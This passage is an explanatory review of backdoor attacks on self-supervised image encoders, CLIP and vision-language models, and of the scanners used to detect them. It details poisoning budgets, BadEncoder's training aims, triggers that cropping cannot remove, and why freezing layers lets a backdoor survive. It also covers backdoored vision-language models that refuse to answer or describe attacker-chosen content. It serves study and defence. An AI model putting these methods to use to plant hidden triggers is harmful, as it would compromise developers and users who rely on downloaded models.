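# Backdoors in self-supervised and multimodal models: how they persist and how scanners look for them

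## What are backdoors, encoders and scanners?

A developer who wants to sort photographs of vehicles rarely trains a vision system from scratch. It is easier to download an image encoder, a network that somebody else has trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers, and train a small classifier on those numbers. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies ships and trucks in tests, but labels a ship as a truck when a small patch is added to the photograph. It does the same with a bird or a frog. The fault is in the downloaded encoder, even though the developer trained the classifier properly on clean pictures. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses the ship and truck example to illustrate how this can happen.

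Such a fault is called a backdoor. It is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Many researchers call it a "Trojan" instead. The trigger here is the patch, but it can also be a word, or a patch and a word together. The target is the output the backdoor is meant to produce when the trigger is present, here the label "truck". In a model that writes text, the target may be a caption or a whole answer. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, includes backdoors that make the model refuse to answer.

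Most of the literature builds on *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier of American street signs trained to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a special sticker on it. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. A customer who accepts a model only if it scores well on held-out test pictures would therefore accept this one, because none of those pictures has the sticker.

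*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines two numbers that describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the target label. If an evaluator stamps the patch on 1,000 pictures and the model labels 970 of them "truck", the ASR is 97%. The evaluator should leave out pictures of real trucks, since a clean model also labels those "truck". An attacker wants a high ASR with clean accuracy close to that of a clean model. Cruder poisoning of the training data, which makes a model worse at everything, would show up as lower clean accuracy.

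Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. Making an adversarial example requires no tampering with training, because the attacker looks for a weakness that an honestly trained model already has. Gu and colleagues compare these weaknesses to bugs. The attacker usually has to work out a new alteration for each picture, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on any picture.

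Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from universal adversarial patches, which are single patches that fool a clean model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor and point to two differences. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, while the shape of a universal patch depends on the model. A planted trigger also usually succeeds much more often. These differences are less help to someone who finds a patch that sends most pictures to one label but has only the model and doesn't know how it was made.

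### Encoders and embeddings

The list of numbers that an encoder produces for an input is its embedding. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) trained a main network that produces 2,048 numbers per image. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. The important information is which embeddings lie close to each other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as vectors and divides the sum of their entry-by-entry products by the product of their lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions.

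A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose one truck photograph has the embedding (4, 3) and another has (3, 4). Both embeddings have length 5 and their products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A ship at (−3, 4) has similarity (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 with the first truck. When the trigger is stamped on the ship, a backdoored encoder moves its embedding to (5, 3). Its similarity is now about 0.99 with the first truck and about −0.10 with its own unstamped version. Any classifier that works from these embeddings will label the stamped ship a truck.

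Real encoders show the same pattern. Feng and colleagues took 1,024 random pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged their pairwise cosine similarities.

| | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean encoder | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

On ordinary pictures the two encoders look much alike. With the trigger, the backdoored encoder gives nearly the same embedding to everything.

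None of this requires labels. In self-supervised learning a network trains on data that no person has labelled, and the data themselves supply the exercise. Chen and colleagues used a form of it called contrastive learning, in a method named SimCLR. They take a batch of images and make two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network then has to give similar outputs to two views of one image and dissimilar outputs to views of different images. For each view, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

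loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity with the other view of the same image, the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, the matching one included, and τ, the "temperature", sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take a batch of two images, so four views, with τ = 0.5. If a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with the two strangers, the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities are 0.1, the loss is about 1.10. (SimCLR computes these similarities after a small extra network, which its users throw away once training ends.) The word "truck" appears nowhere in this procedure, and yet embeddings of trucks tend to end up near each other, because trucks look alike in ways that survive cropping and recolouring.

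CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), replaces the second view with a caption. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs gathered from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for every mismatched pair in the batch. Each batch of 32,768 pairs gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. After training, images and sentences share one embedding space, so a picture of a truck lies near the sentence "a photo of a truck".

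A user can put a finished encoder to work on a downstream task, meaning whatever the user actually wants done, in three main ways.

- **Linear probe.** The user freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for some labelled examples, and trains a linear classifier on them, which does no more than add up the numbers in the embedding with a learned weight for each. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training pictures, a linear probe on SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy.
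- **Zero-shot classification.** The user trains nothing. The text encoder embeds one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a ship", and each picture gets the class whose sentence is most similar to it. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet in this way, without any of the labelled training pictures.
- **Full fine-tuning.** The user goes on training the whole network, encoder included, on labelled examples. This usually gives better accuracy than a linear probe, at a higher cost.

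A backdoored encoder can compromise linear probes, zero-shot classifiers and fine-tuned models. Linear probes and zero-shot classifiers leave the encoder's weights as the supplier shipped them. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it is the only one of the three uses that could, in principle, overwrite the backdoor.

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the task of visual question answering, in which a model must answer a free-form question about an image accurately and in ordinary language. Models such as BLIP-2 do this by joining a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, as *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The trigger for a backdoor in such a model can be in the image or the question. A dual-key backdoor puts one part of the trigger in each and activates only when both parts are present.

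### Who could tamper, and what the defender has

The supplier of training data is the furthest removed from the finished model. Nobody can look through 400 million captioned pictures, and the web addresses that host them can change owners. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could buy an expired domain that hosts part of a large dataset and serve altered files to everyone who still downloads from it. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested ways of finding Trojans.

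The supplier of a model has much more control. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers a provider that puts a backdoor into its own encoder before sharing it. Gu and colleagues consider a contractor whom a customer pays to train a model. The contractor can change anything about the training as long as the model has the agreed architecture and accuracy.

Jia and colleagues also describe an attacker who supplies an adapted model. This attacker takes a clean encoder from a reputable provider, alters it, and republishes it on a site such as GitHub. They need neither the original data nor the computing power to train from scratch. Because people routinely adapt and re-share models, the republished copy may not look suspicious.

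The review by Gao and colleagues lists other points of attack, including the software libraries developers use for training, training shared among many participants, and the memory of the machine running the finished model. Inspection before deployment can't catch an attack on a running machine's memory, because the attack happens afterward.

Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently turning up outside the laboratory, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack. They are not much reassured, because the incentive to plant triggers grows as more systems come to depend on AI. The scans are also weak evidence that triggers are absent, since a detector can miss them.

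The defender in most of this research is the person who downloads the model. She has the weights, so she can run the model on any input and calculate how small changes to the input would change the output. She usually has a few clean samples as well, but not the training data. She doesn't know the trigger, the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Feng and colleagues say that a defender who had the whole pretraining dataset could train a clean encoder on it instead of scanning, though she would also need enough computing power.

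### Scanning models and checking inputs

Before deploying a model, a defender can run a scanner, which examines the model itself and returns a verdict or a score for how suspicious it is. If the score is high, she can reject the model or try to repair it. Once the model is in use, she can run an input check, which examines each picture or question as it arrives and decides whether it carries a trigger. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), scanning often takes more expertise or computing power, but the defender does it once and need not audit every input afterwards.

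An advantage of input checks is that the trigger is present at the moment of attack. A scanner has to work without having seen the trigger, so many scanners rely on trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that would activate a backdoor if the model has one. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists this approach as trigger reconstruction, alongside methods that inspect a trained model for other signs of poisoning.

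To compare scanners, researchers run them on models they already know to be backdoored or clean. They usually summarize the results with the AUC, which is the chance that the scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a scanner gives two backdoored models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, it ranks five correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

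TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues recount that the competing teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip extreme values to avoid the penalty. TrojAI then switched to AUC, which avoids that problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, AUC doesn't set a threshold, so the user still has to choose the score above which a model counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also raises more false alarms, in which the scanner flags a clean model.

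Even a scanner with a good AUC can raise mostly false alarms when few of the models it scans have backdoors. A hypothetical scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones would raise 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones on a test set of 1,000 backdoored and 1,000 clean models. On a repository of 10,000 models of which 10 have backdoors, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct. This contrast is realistic because roughly half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's testers built contained Trojans, while a public repository presumably holds a far smaller share.

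Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes can look backdoored, and so can a clean model with a strong adversarial patch. The testers tried to build models that were accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial examples to avoid this confusion, but it persisted. Some clean models also have natural Trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses acquired in ordinary training, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a weakness even though nobody planted it. Whether flagging it counts as a false alarm depends on whether the user wanted to detect tampering or find out if the model is safe to use.

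## How can training without labels plant a backdoor?

The stop-sign backdoor in *BadNets* depended on false labels, because the attacker labelled training pictures of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. SimCLR and CLIP train without class labels, so an attacker has none to falsify. The people training the encoder may not know which classes its users will want to tell apart.

An attacker can still change which inputs the encoder treats as similar, as with the stamped ship whose embedding moved next to the trucks. Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that this gives the attacker less control than false labels do. The attacker can only move an embedding and hope that someone else's classifier assigns the desired label to its new position.

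Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, concluded that training without labels may not protect models against backdoors, although earlier studies had found that it makes them more robust to adversarial examples and corrupted labels. They argue that giving similar embeddings to different views of one image helps an encoder resist adversarial examples but may also be what makes it vulnerable to backdoors.

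### Altering a finished encoder

BadEncoder, an attack by Jia, Liu and Gong, further trains a clean encoder to give any picture with the trigger an embedding close to that of a reference image, such as a truck photograph from the internet. The training also aims to keep the embeddings of the reference image and ordinary pictures as they were in the clean encoder.

The attack needs the second aim because, without it, the training could bring the triggered pictures and the truck photograph together by moving the photograph, and a later classifier might not label the place where they meet "truck". Jia and colleagues tested this by dropping one aim at a time. They pretrained their encoder on CIFAR-10 and used STL10, another collection of photographs in ten classes, as the downstream task.

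| Aim dropped | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Triggered pictures move to the reference image | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| The reference image stays put | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Ordinary pictures stay put | 50.08% | 9.09% |

An attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% means that the attack failed completely. One test picture in ten is a truck, and the evaluation included them, so even a classifier built on a clean encoder scored 10.38%. Dropping the third aim ruined the classifier's accuracy so badly that it misclassified the reference image, which made the attack fail too.

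The choice of reference image had a similar effect. With three different truck photographs as the reference, the ASR was 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The attacker chose where the encoder placed the triggered pictures, but their label depended on the downstream classifier. It had misclassified the second and third photographs, and the triggered pictures got the same wrong labels. The last ASR is well below 10%, so the trigger was apparently moving even real trucks out of the truck class.

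When the classifier recognised the reference image, BadEncoder's ASR ranged from 95.04% to 99.73% across six combinations of pretraining data and downstream task. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean encoder's in most cases. The exception was SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, where accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to produce better features for these cluttered pictures.

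The method also worked on encoders that companies had released. On an image encoder from Google, the ASR was at least 98.93%, and on CLIP it was at least 99.33% with trained classifiers and 99.82% with zero-shot classification. Jia and colleagues had no access to CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so they used CIFAR-10 images instead. In a separate test on a smaller encoder, they used food photographs, which had little to do with the pretraining data, and the ASR was still between 84.80% and 98.15%. These results support their claim that a third party could tamper with an encoder without its original training data.

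### Poisoning captioned pictures

An attacker without access to the encoder can still post poisoned pictures online, where someone may collect them as training data. Carlini and Terzis tested this on CLIP-style models, using pictures that contained a small patch and were paired with captions about the target class. CLIP's training pulls each picture towards its own caption. Because the poisoned pictures have little in common except the patch, the image encoder learns to associate the patch with the target class.

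This outcome isn't guaranteed, because training can adjust either of the two encoders. It could move the captions' embeddings towards those of the pictures and leave the image encoder unharmed. Carlini and Terzis used a variety of captions to make this less likely. They reasoned that changing how the image encoder responds to the poisoned pictures is simpler than changing the embeddings of many different sentences.

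Their main dataset had 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Poisoning 300 of them, or 0.01%, gave an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a later paper on defence, uses the same kind of poisoning to create backdoors for its tests, with 1,500 poisoned pairs in a dataset of the same size.

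A different attack, which makes the model misclassify one particular picture, needed even fewer pairs. Three poisoned pairs out of 3 million achieved this 40% of the time, with the attacker's chosen label being one of 1,000 classes. This is poisoning without a backdoor, since it has no trigger and doesn't affect other pictures. People sometimes quote the figure of three pairs as if it applied to backdoors, which needed about a hundred times as many.

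The percentages may also be misleading when applied to larger datasets. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the attack worked about equally well throughout. With only 75 poisoned pairs, it held up until the dataset reached about a million pairs and then weakened. Over this range, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share, provided there were enough of them. This result can't be extrapolated with much confidence to the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, where 300 pairs would be a far smaller share than any in these experiments. An attacker who had to keep the share at 0.01% would need 40,000 pairs there.

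### Poisoning pictures without captions

When the training data contain only pictures, the attack must work through the way training matches two views of the same picture, because there are no captions to falsify.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) put a patch on pictures that already showed the target class, such as Rottweilers. They poisoned about 650 pictures, half of the class and 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After pretraining, they trained a linear classifier on clean labelled pictures and counted false positives, which were patched pictures of other things that the classifier assigned to the target class. The table gives averages over ten combinations of target and trigger.

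| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v2 (matches views) | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL (matches views) | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF (matches views) | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw (reorders shuffled pieces) | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet (predicts rotation) | 49 | 63 |

The test set has about 5,000 pictures, so 1,442 false positives mean an attack success rate of roughly 29%, and 461 mean roughly 9%. Individual results varied widely. BYOL with gas masks as the target gave 3,682 false positives, while MSF with Rottweilers gave 14, no more than a clean encoder would give.

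Saha and colleagues take the contrast between the methods as evidence that matching views lets the backdoor in. The evidence is suggestive, but Jigsaw and RotNet are weak methods whose classifiers had only about 20% accuracy on clean pictures. Their models may not have linked the patch to dogs because they learned little about dogs. A better comparison is the masked autoencoder, a newer method that learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture and doesn't match views. Its accuracy was 64%, and the attack raised its false positives only from 13 to 82. However, the experimenters fine-tuned that whole network instead of training a linear classifier on top, so they can't tell whether the training method or the fine-tuning protected it.

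Saha and colleagues attribute the backdoor to a shortcut in training. Two random crops of a Rottweiler may show different parts of the dog in different colours, but the patch looks nearly the same in both. The network can make the two embeddings similar by learning to detect the patch. Since the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the network learns it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. To test this, they made the patch appear in only one of the two crops, and the false positives for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52.

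CTRL, the attack by Li and colleagues, replaces the patch with a faint change spread over the whole picture, which cropping can't remove. Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Let x be a picture from the target class, r the trigger and f the encoder. They assume that the embedding of the triggered picture x* is a mixture,

f(x*) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Training tries to raise the similarity between two views of x*. If x⁺ and r⁺ are the second view's versions of the picture and the trigger, that similarity is

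(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The first term compares the picture with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term compares the picture with the trigger, so training can raise the total by making their embeddings similar. Li and colleagues call this entanglement. With α = 0.3, the first two terms have weights of 0.49 and 0.09, and each of the two products in the last term has a weight of 0.21. Real encoders satisfy the mixing assumption only approximately, so the calculation shows why the effect is plausible but does not predict its size.

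In the CTRL paper's own comparison, where every attack poisoned 1% of the data, CTRL had an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.9% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% to 39.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Saha's attack, usually known as SSL-Backdoor, had an ASR of 33.2% to 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% to 10.2% on the ImageNet subset. The CTRL paper's abstract gives an ASR of at least 99%, which is higher than any result in this comparison.

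CorruptEncoder, introduced by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, exploits the random cropping used in contrastive learning. The attacker composes images so that one random crop often contains an object from the target class while the other contains the trigger without the object. To match the two crops, the encoder has to give the trigger an embedding similar to the object's.

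This result differs from that of Saha and colleagues, who found that a trigger in only one view did almost nothing. The likely reason is that both of their views came from a picture of the dog, so the network could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. In a CorruptEncoder picture, the crop with the trigger often has no dog in it, so the network can't match the views that way. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking both crops from neighbouring regions, so that the object and the trigger would rarely be in separate views. The ASR fell, as expected from their explanation, but the encoder also became less useful.

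The comparison of the attacks covered four downstream tasks and used an encoder pretrained on the first dataset below. CorruptEncoder needed to poison 0.5% of the pretraining data.

| Downstream task | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | CorruptEncoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet100-A | 5.5% | 28.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet100-B | 14.3% | 20.5% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1% | 18% | 89% |

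These figures come from the inventors of the winning attack, and such rates can vary widely between laboratories. PoisonedEncoder, an older attack, is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 76.7% for it on ImageNet100-A, while Li and colleagues had measured 1.0% to 1.4% on their own 100-class subset. Li and colleagues note that the attack was designed to misdirect specific pictures and doesn't generalise to every picture with a trigger, so the two groups probably adapted it differently.

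SSL-Backdoor also did better in tests by Han, Sun and colleagues (2024). In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, they measured an average ASR of 50.68% before any defence, with individual results from about 20% to 80%. They deliberately gave the attacker generous conditions, such as letting it poison more than half of the target class. BadEncoder averaged 97.67% in the same experiments. An attacker who can alter the encoder therefore has a much more dependable method than SSL-Backdoor or CTRL, though CorruptEncoder comes close on some tasks. Defenders still test against both kinds of attacker. For example, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses BadEncoder for an attacker who controls training and CTRL for one who poisons the data.

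### Where triggered pictures end up

In the earlier table of similarities, the trigger made the pictures' representations only slightly more similar with a clean encoder. Some increase is unsurprising, since the pictures now all have the same patch. With the backdoored encoder, the average similarity rose to 0.99.

Feng and colleagues describe the result as a dense area in the embedding space. Pictures of ships, birds and frogs normally occupy separate clusters, but adding the trigger moves them all to almost the same place, next to the attacker's reference image. In their plots, the clusters of ordinary pictures closely surround this area. They infer that a small change is enough to move a picture into it. A clean encoder spreads its embeddings more widely and has no such area, so giving many different pictures similar embeddings requires a larger change.

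Poisoned captions also make pictures with the trigger group together, but less tightly. Carlini and Terzis found that two random pictures with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. Their "backdoor z-score", which measures how far the average similarity of triggered pictures lies above the normal range, was about five standard deviations. The grouping may be looser because the target is a set of differently worded captions instead of a single image, a point Feng and colleagues make about text targets in general. The figures of 0.78 and 0.99 also come from different encoders and datasets, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that captions produce a looser grouping.

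The z-score varies less than the ASR from one trained model to the next, so estimating it reliably takes fewer training runs. Carlini and Terzis used it to compare networks of different sizes. A network with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes did, with scores as different as 0.3 and 5.4, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Within this range, the larger and more accurate models were easier to backdoor. The 30-million-parameter network is small by current standards, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about models hundreds of times its size.

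When the attacker poisons only unlabelled pictures, the embeddings of triggered pictures tend to land among those of real members of the target class. Saha and colleagues saw this in a plot of the embeddings, and it also affected their classifiers' errors. In one experiment on the full ImageNet, which distinguishes many breeds of dog, the target was Rottweiler. The five most common false labels for triggered pictures were all dog breeds, and Doberman was more common than Rottweiler. The trigger had moved pictures into the region for dogs, which the downstream classifier divided among breeds in its own way. An ASR that counts only "Rottweiler" would miss many of the errors the trigger caused.

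This mixing also makes the triggered pictures harder to single out. Li and colleagues tested an existing defence that looks for a statistical difference between the embeddings of triggered pictures and those of real members of the target class. It failed because CTRL makes the two overlap.

### Do subtle triggers work without labels?

Attackers of ordinary classifiers have moved from visible patches to triggers that are hard to see. WaNet slightly warps the whole picture, and Invisible adds faint noise that differs for each picture. Feng and colleagues put both into the BadEncoder procedure, changing only the trigger, and tested them on STL10. The attack success rate was 10.23% for WaNet and 10.02% for Invisible, against 99.73% for the patch. The test set has ten equal classes, so the first two rates are what one would expect without a backdoor.

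Feng and colleagues attribute much of a backdoor's success in supervised learning to false labels. If every warped picture is labeled "truck", training keeps adjusting the network until it detects whatever those pictures have in common, however faint. Self-supervised learning only indicates which inputs should be similar or dissimilar, so they argue that a trigger without distinct and obvious features is too weak to become linked to the target. They concluded that triggers that cover the whole image and vary between pictures can hardly succeed against self-supervised encoders.

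CTRL already showed that an invisible trigger covering the whole image can work. But it makes the same kind of change to every picture, so it doesn't show whether a trigger that varies from picture to picture could work.

GhostEncoder, an attack from later in 2023, does use a trigger that varies. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *GhostEncoder*, add faint noise that differs between pictures but encodes the same hidden message in all of them. They then alter the encoder with the same three aims as BadEncoder. These are their results for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10:

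| Downstream task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, GhostEncoder | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, GhostEncoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL10 | 8.61% | 96.57% | 76.14% | 76.28% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 4.83% | 65.19% | 81.84% | 64.92% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 20.98% | 24.41% | 61.72% | 55.98% |

The STL10 result shows that the earlier conclusion doesn't hold in general, since Invisible, a trigger from the same family, had failed on the same downstream task. The shared message may explain the difference, because it gives the encoder something constant to detect even though the noise varies. Wang and colleagues don't isolate this factor, and they also adjusted the strength of the noise to the downstream task, so the cause remains uncertain.

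On the other two tasks, the earlier pessimism about such triggers looks more reasonable. On house numbers, the attack's success rate was barely above the clean encoder's 20.98%, whereas a patch reached 99.14%. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded about two times in three, but clean accuracy fell by 17 points. Wang and colleagues describe their attack as preserving the encoder's usefulness, which is true on STL10 but hard to reconcile with that drop. A user who knew roughly how well a clean encoder performs on traffic signs would have noticed a problem with this one.

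## Why does a backdoor survive training on clean data?

A developer who downloads a backdoored encoder usually trains something with it on clean, correctly labelled pictures. Whether this weakens the backdoor depends mostly on which weights the developer allows to change. If the encoder stays frozen, the backdoor survives for a geometric reason. If the developer retrains the whole network, the backdoor may survive, weaken or disappear.

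### When the encoder stays frozen

Take the stamped ship and the reference photograph of a truck, and suppose that their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Call the two embeddings u and v, and scale both to length 1. The squared distance between them is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 1 + 1 − 2(0.99) = 0.02

so they lie about 0.141 apart. A linear probe gives class k the score wₖ·z + bₖ for an embedding z, where training sets the weight vector wₖ and the constant bₖ, and it picks the class with the highest score. The lead of "truck" over "ship" is therefore

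lead(z) = (w_truck − w_ship)·z + (b_truck − b_ship)

The constants are the same for both pictures, so they cancel when one lead is subtracted from the other:

|lead(u) − lead(v)| = |(w_truck − w_ship)·(u − v)| ≤ 0.141 × ‖w_truck − w_ship‖

The last step holds because the dot product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths. If the difference between the two weight vectors has length 10, the lead can change by at most 1.41. If a probe scores "truck" 2 points above the other class on the reference photograph, it must still score "truck" at least 0.59 points above that class on the stamped ship. If "truck" also has a large enough lead over every remaining class, the probe labels the stamped ship "truck".

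This argument holds however the developer trained the probe. More clean data may even help the attacker, because the backdoor needs the probe to have a large lead on the reference photograph, and a probe that recognises trucks well tends to have one.

The bound describes the worst case. If the small gap between u and v pointed in a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the lead would typically change by only about one forty-fifth of the maximum. A backdoor can therefore work even where the bound guarantees nothing. This matters for looser backdoors, such as the poisoned-caption attack of Carlini and Terzis, where two pictures with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78. At that similarity the embeddings are 0.66 apart, and the lead in the example could change by as much as 6.6. (The calculation also assumes that the probe works on embeddings scaled to length 1. Without the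 scaling, any difference in length adds to the distance.)

The same reasoning applies to zero-shot classification, where the embeddings of the class captions serve as the weight vectors. It applies less well to classifiers with several layers, which can magnify small differences in their input. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers with two hidden layers on their backdoored encoders, so the high success rates of BadEncoder are not strictly results about linear probes. But magnification doesn't seem to have hurt the attack. When they varied the classifier's size, training time and learning rate (the size of each training step), the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 93.96% and 99.96%.

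A language model can also inherit a backdoor from an encoder. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tampered only with the vision encoders of large vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. The models then described things the attacker had chosen instead of what was in the picture, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder's output, so it cannot independently detect the error.

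### When the downstream task has no matching class

Suppose the attacker aimed for "truck" but the developer trains a classifier to read house numbers. The trigger still moves every picture to the same small region of the embedding space, where the classifier assigns one of its ten digits. The same derivation applies, with "truck" replaced by the digit that scores highest in that region. If that digit outscores the others by enough, most triggered pictures would get the same wrong digit. The attacker can still cause errors but has not chosen which digit the classifier outputs.

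Even when the classifier has a class with the right name, BadEncoder fails if the classifier misclassifies the reference photograph. An attacker can reduce this risk by using several photographs. When Jia and colleagues used three together, the attack success rate was 99.24%, although two of them had failed on their own.

Some backdoors target a class that the model doesn't have yet. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies these "latent backdoors", which an attacker puts into a "teacher" model. In its example, a network that recognises celebrities contains a backdoor for someone who isn't a celebrity yet. The backdoor has no label to produce until a customer builds a "student" model from the teacher and adds that person to it. Testing the teacher's outputs can't reveal the target, because the teacher has no output for it.

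An attacker who doesn't know which person the customer will add can target several people. In a test with politicians' faces, the attack success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets and was still 60% with nine.

### When only the last layers change

In experiments on ordinary supervised networks, Yao and colleagues varied how much of the network the customer retrained. They linked the trigger to the target's features at an internal layer the customer was expected to leave frozen. The customer then trained the last one or two layers on clean data.

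| Student's task | Layers retrained | ASR | Accuracy, backdoored teacher | Accuracy, clean teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | Last 1 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | Last 2 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | Last 2 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | Last 1 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Retraining only the last layer amounts to training a linear probe, so the digit and iris results are direct evidence that linear probes inherit backdoors. The sign and face results show that a backdoor can also survive when the customer retrains one more layer. Yao and colleagues call the students' accuracy comparable to that of students from a clean teacher, which is fair for three of the tasks. But the face model lost more than five points, which a customer might notice if they had a clean model to compare it with.

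They explain the backdoor's survival with a short proof. The frozen layers give triggered inputs and real examples of the target nearly the same internal features. The later layers receive only those features, so they give both the same label however the customer trains them, provided that, as with the multi-layer classifiers above, they don't magnify the remaining difference too much. The proof doesn't bound that magnification, but the experiments suggest it was small in practice.

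Yao and colleagues then varied how far back the retraining went. In the face network, the backdoor was in the 14th of 16 layers, and the ASR fell to 0% when retraining reached any earlier layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a fall from 99% to 0% when every layer is retrained.

Customers could try to remove the backdoor by retraining more layers, but the student's accuracy fell as more layers were retrained on the same small dataset. People reuse a teacher because they have too little data to train a whole network. The customer also doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor. The supplier usually recommends which layers to freeze, and at the time, tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last one. An attacker who supplies the model can recommend freezing the layers that keep the backdoor intact.

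The figures don't transfer directly to self-supervised encoders. When Jia and colleagues adapted the latent backdoor to one, its ASR never rose above 24.16%. But they used only one picture of the target, and Yao and colleagues had found that using a single picture lowered the average ASR to between 46.6% and 92.4%, depending on the task.

### When every layer can change

Full fine-tuning removes the guarantee because it can change the encoder's embeddings of triggered pictures. But clean data don't directly teach the network to ignore the trigger. A toy model shows both effects. Let c be the ordinary content of a picture, and let r be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. A hidden unit computes h = pc + qr, and the model's score for the target is ah, where p, q and a are weights.

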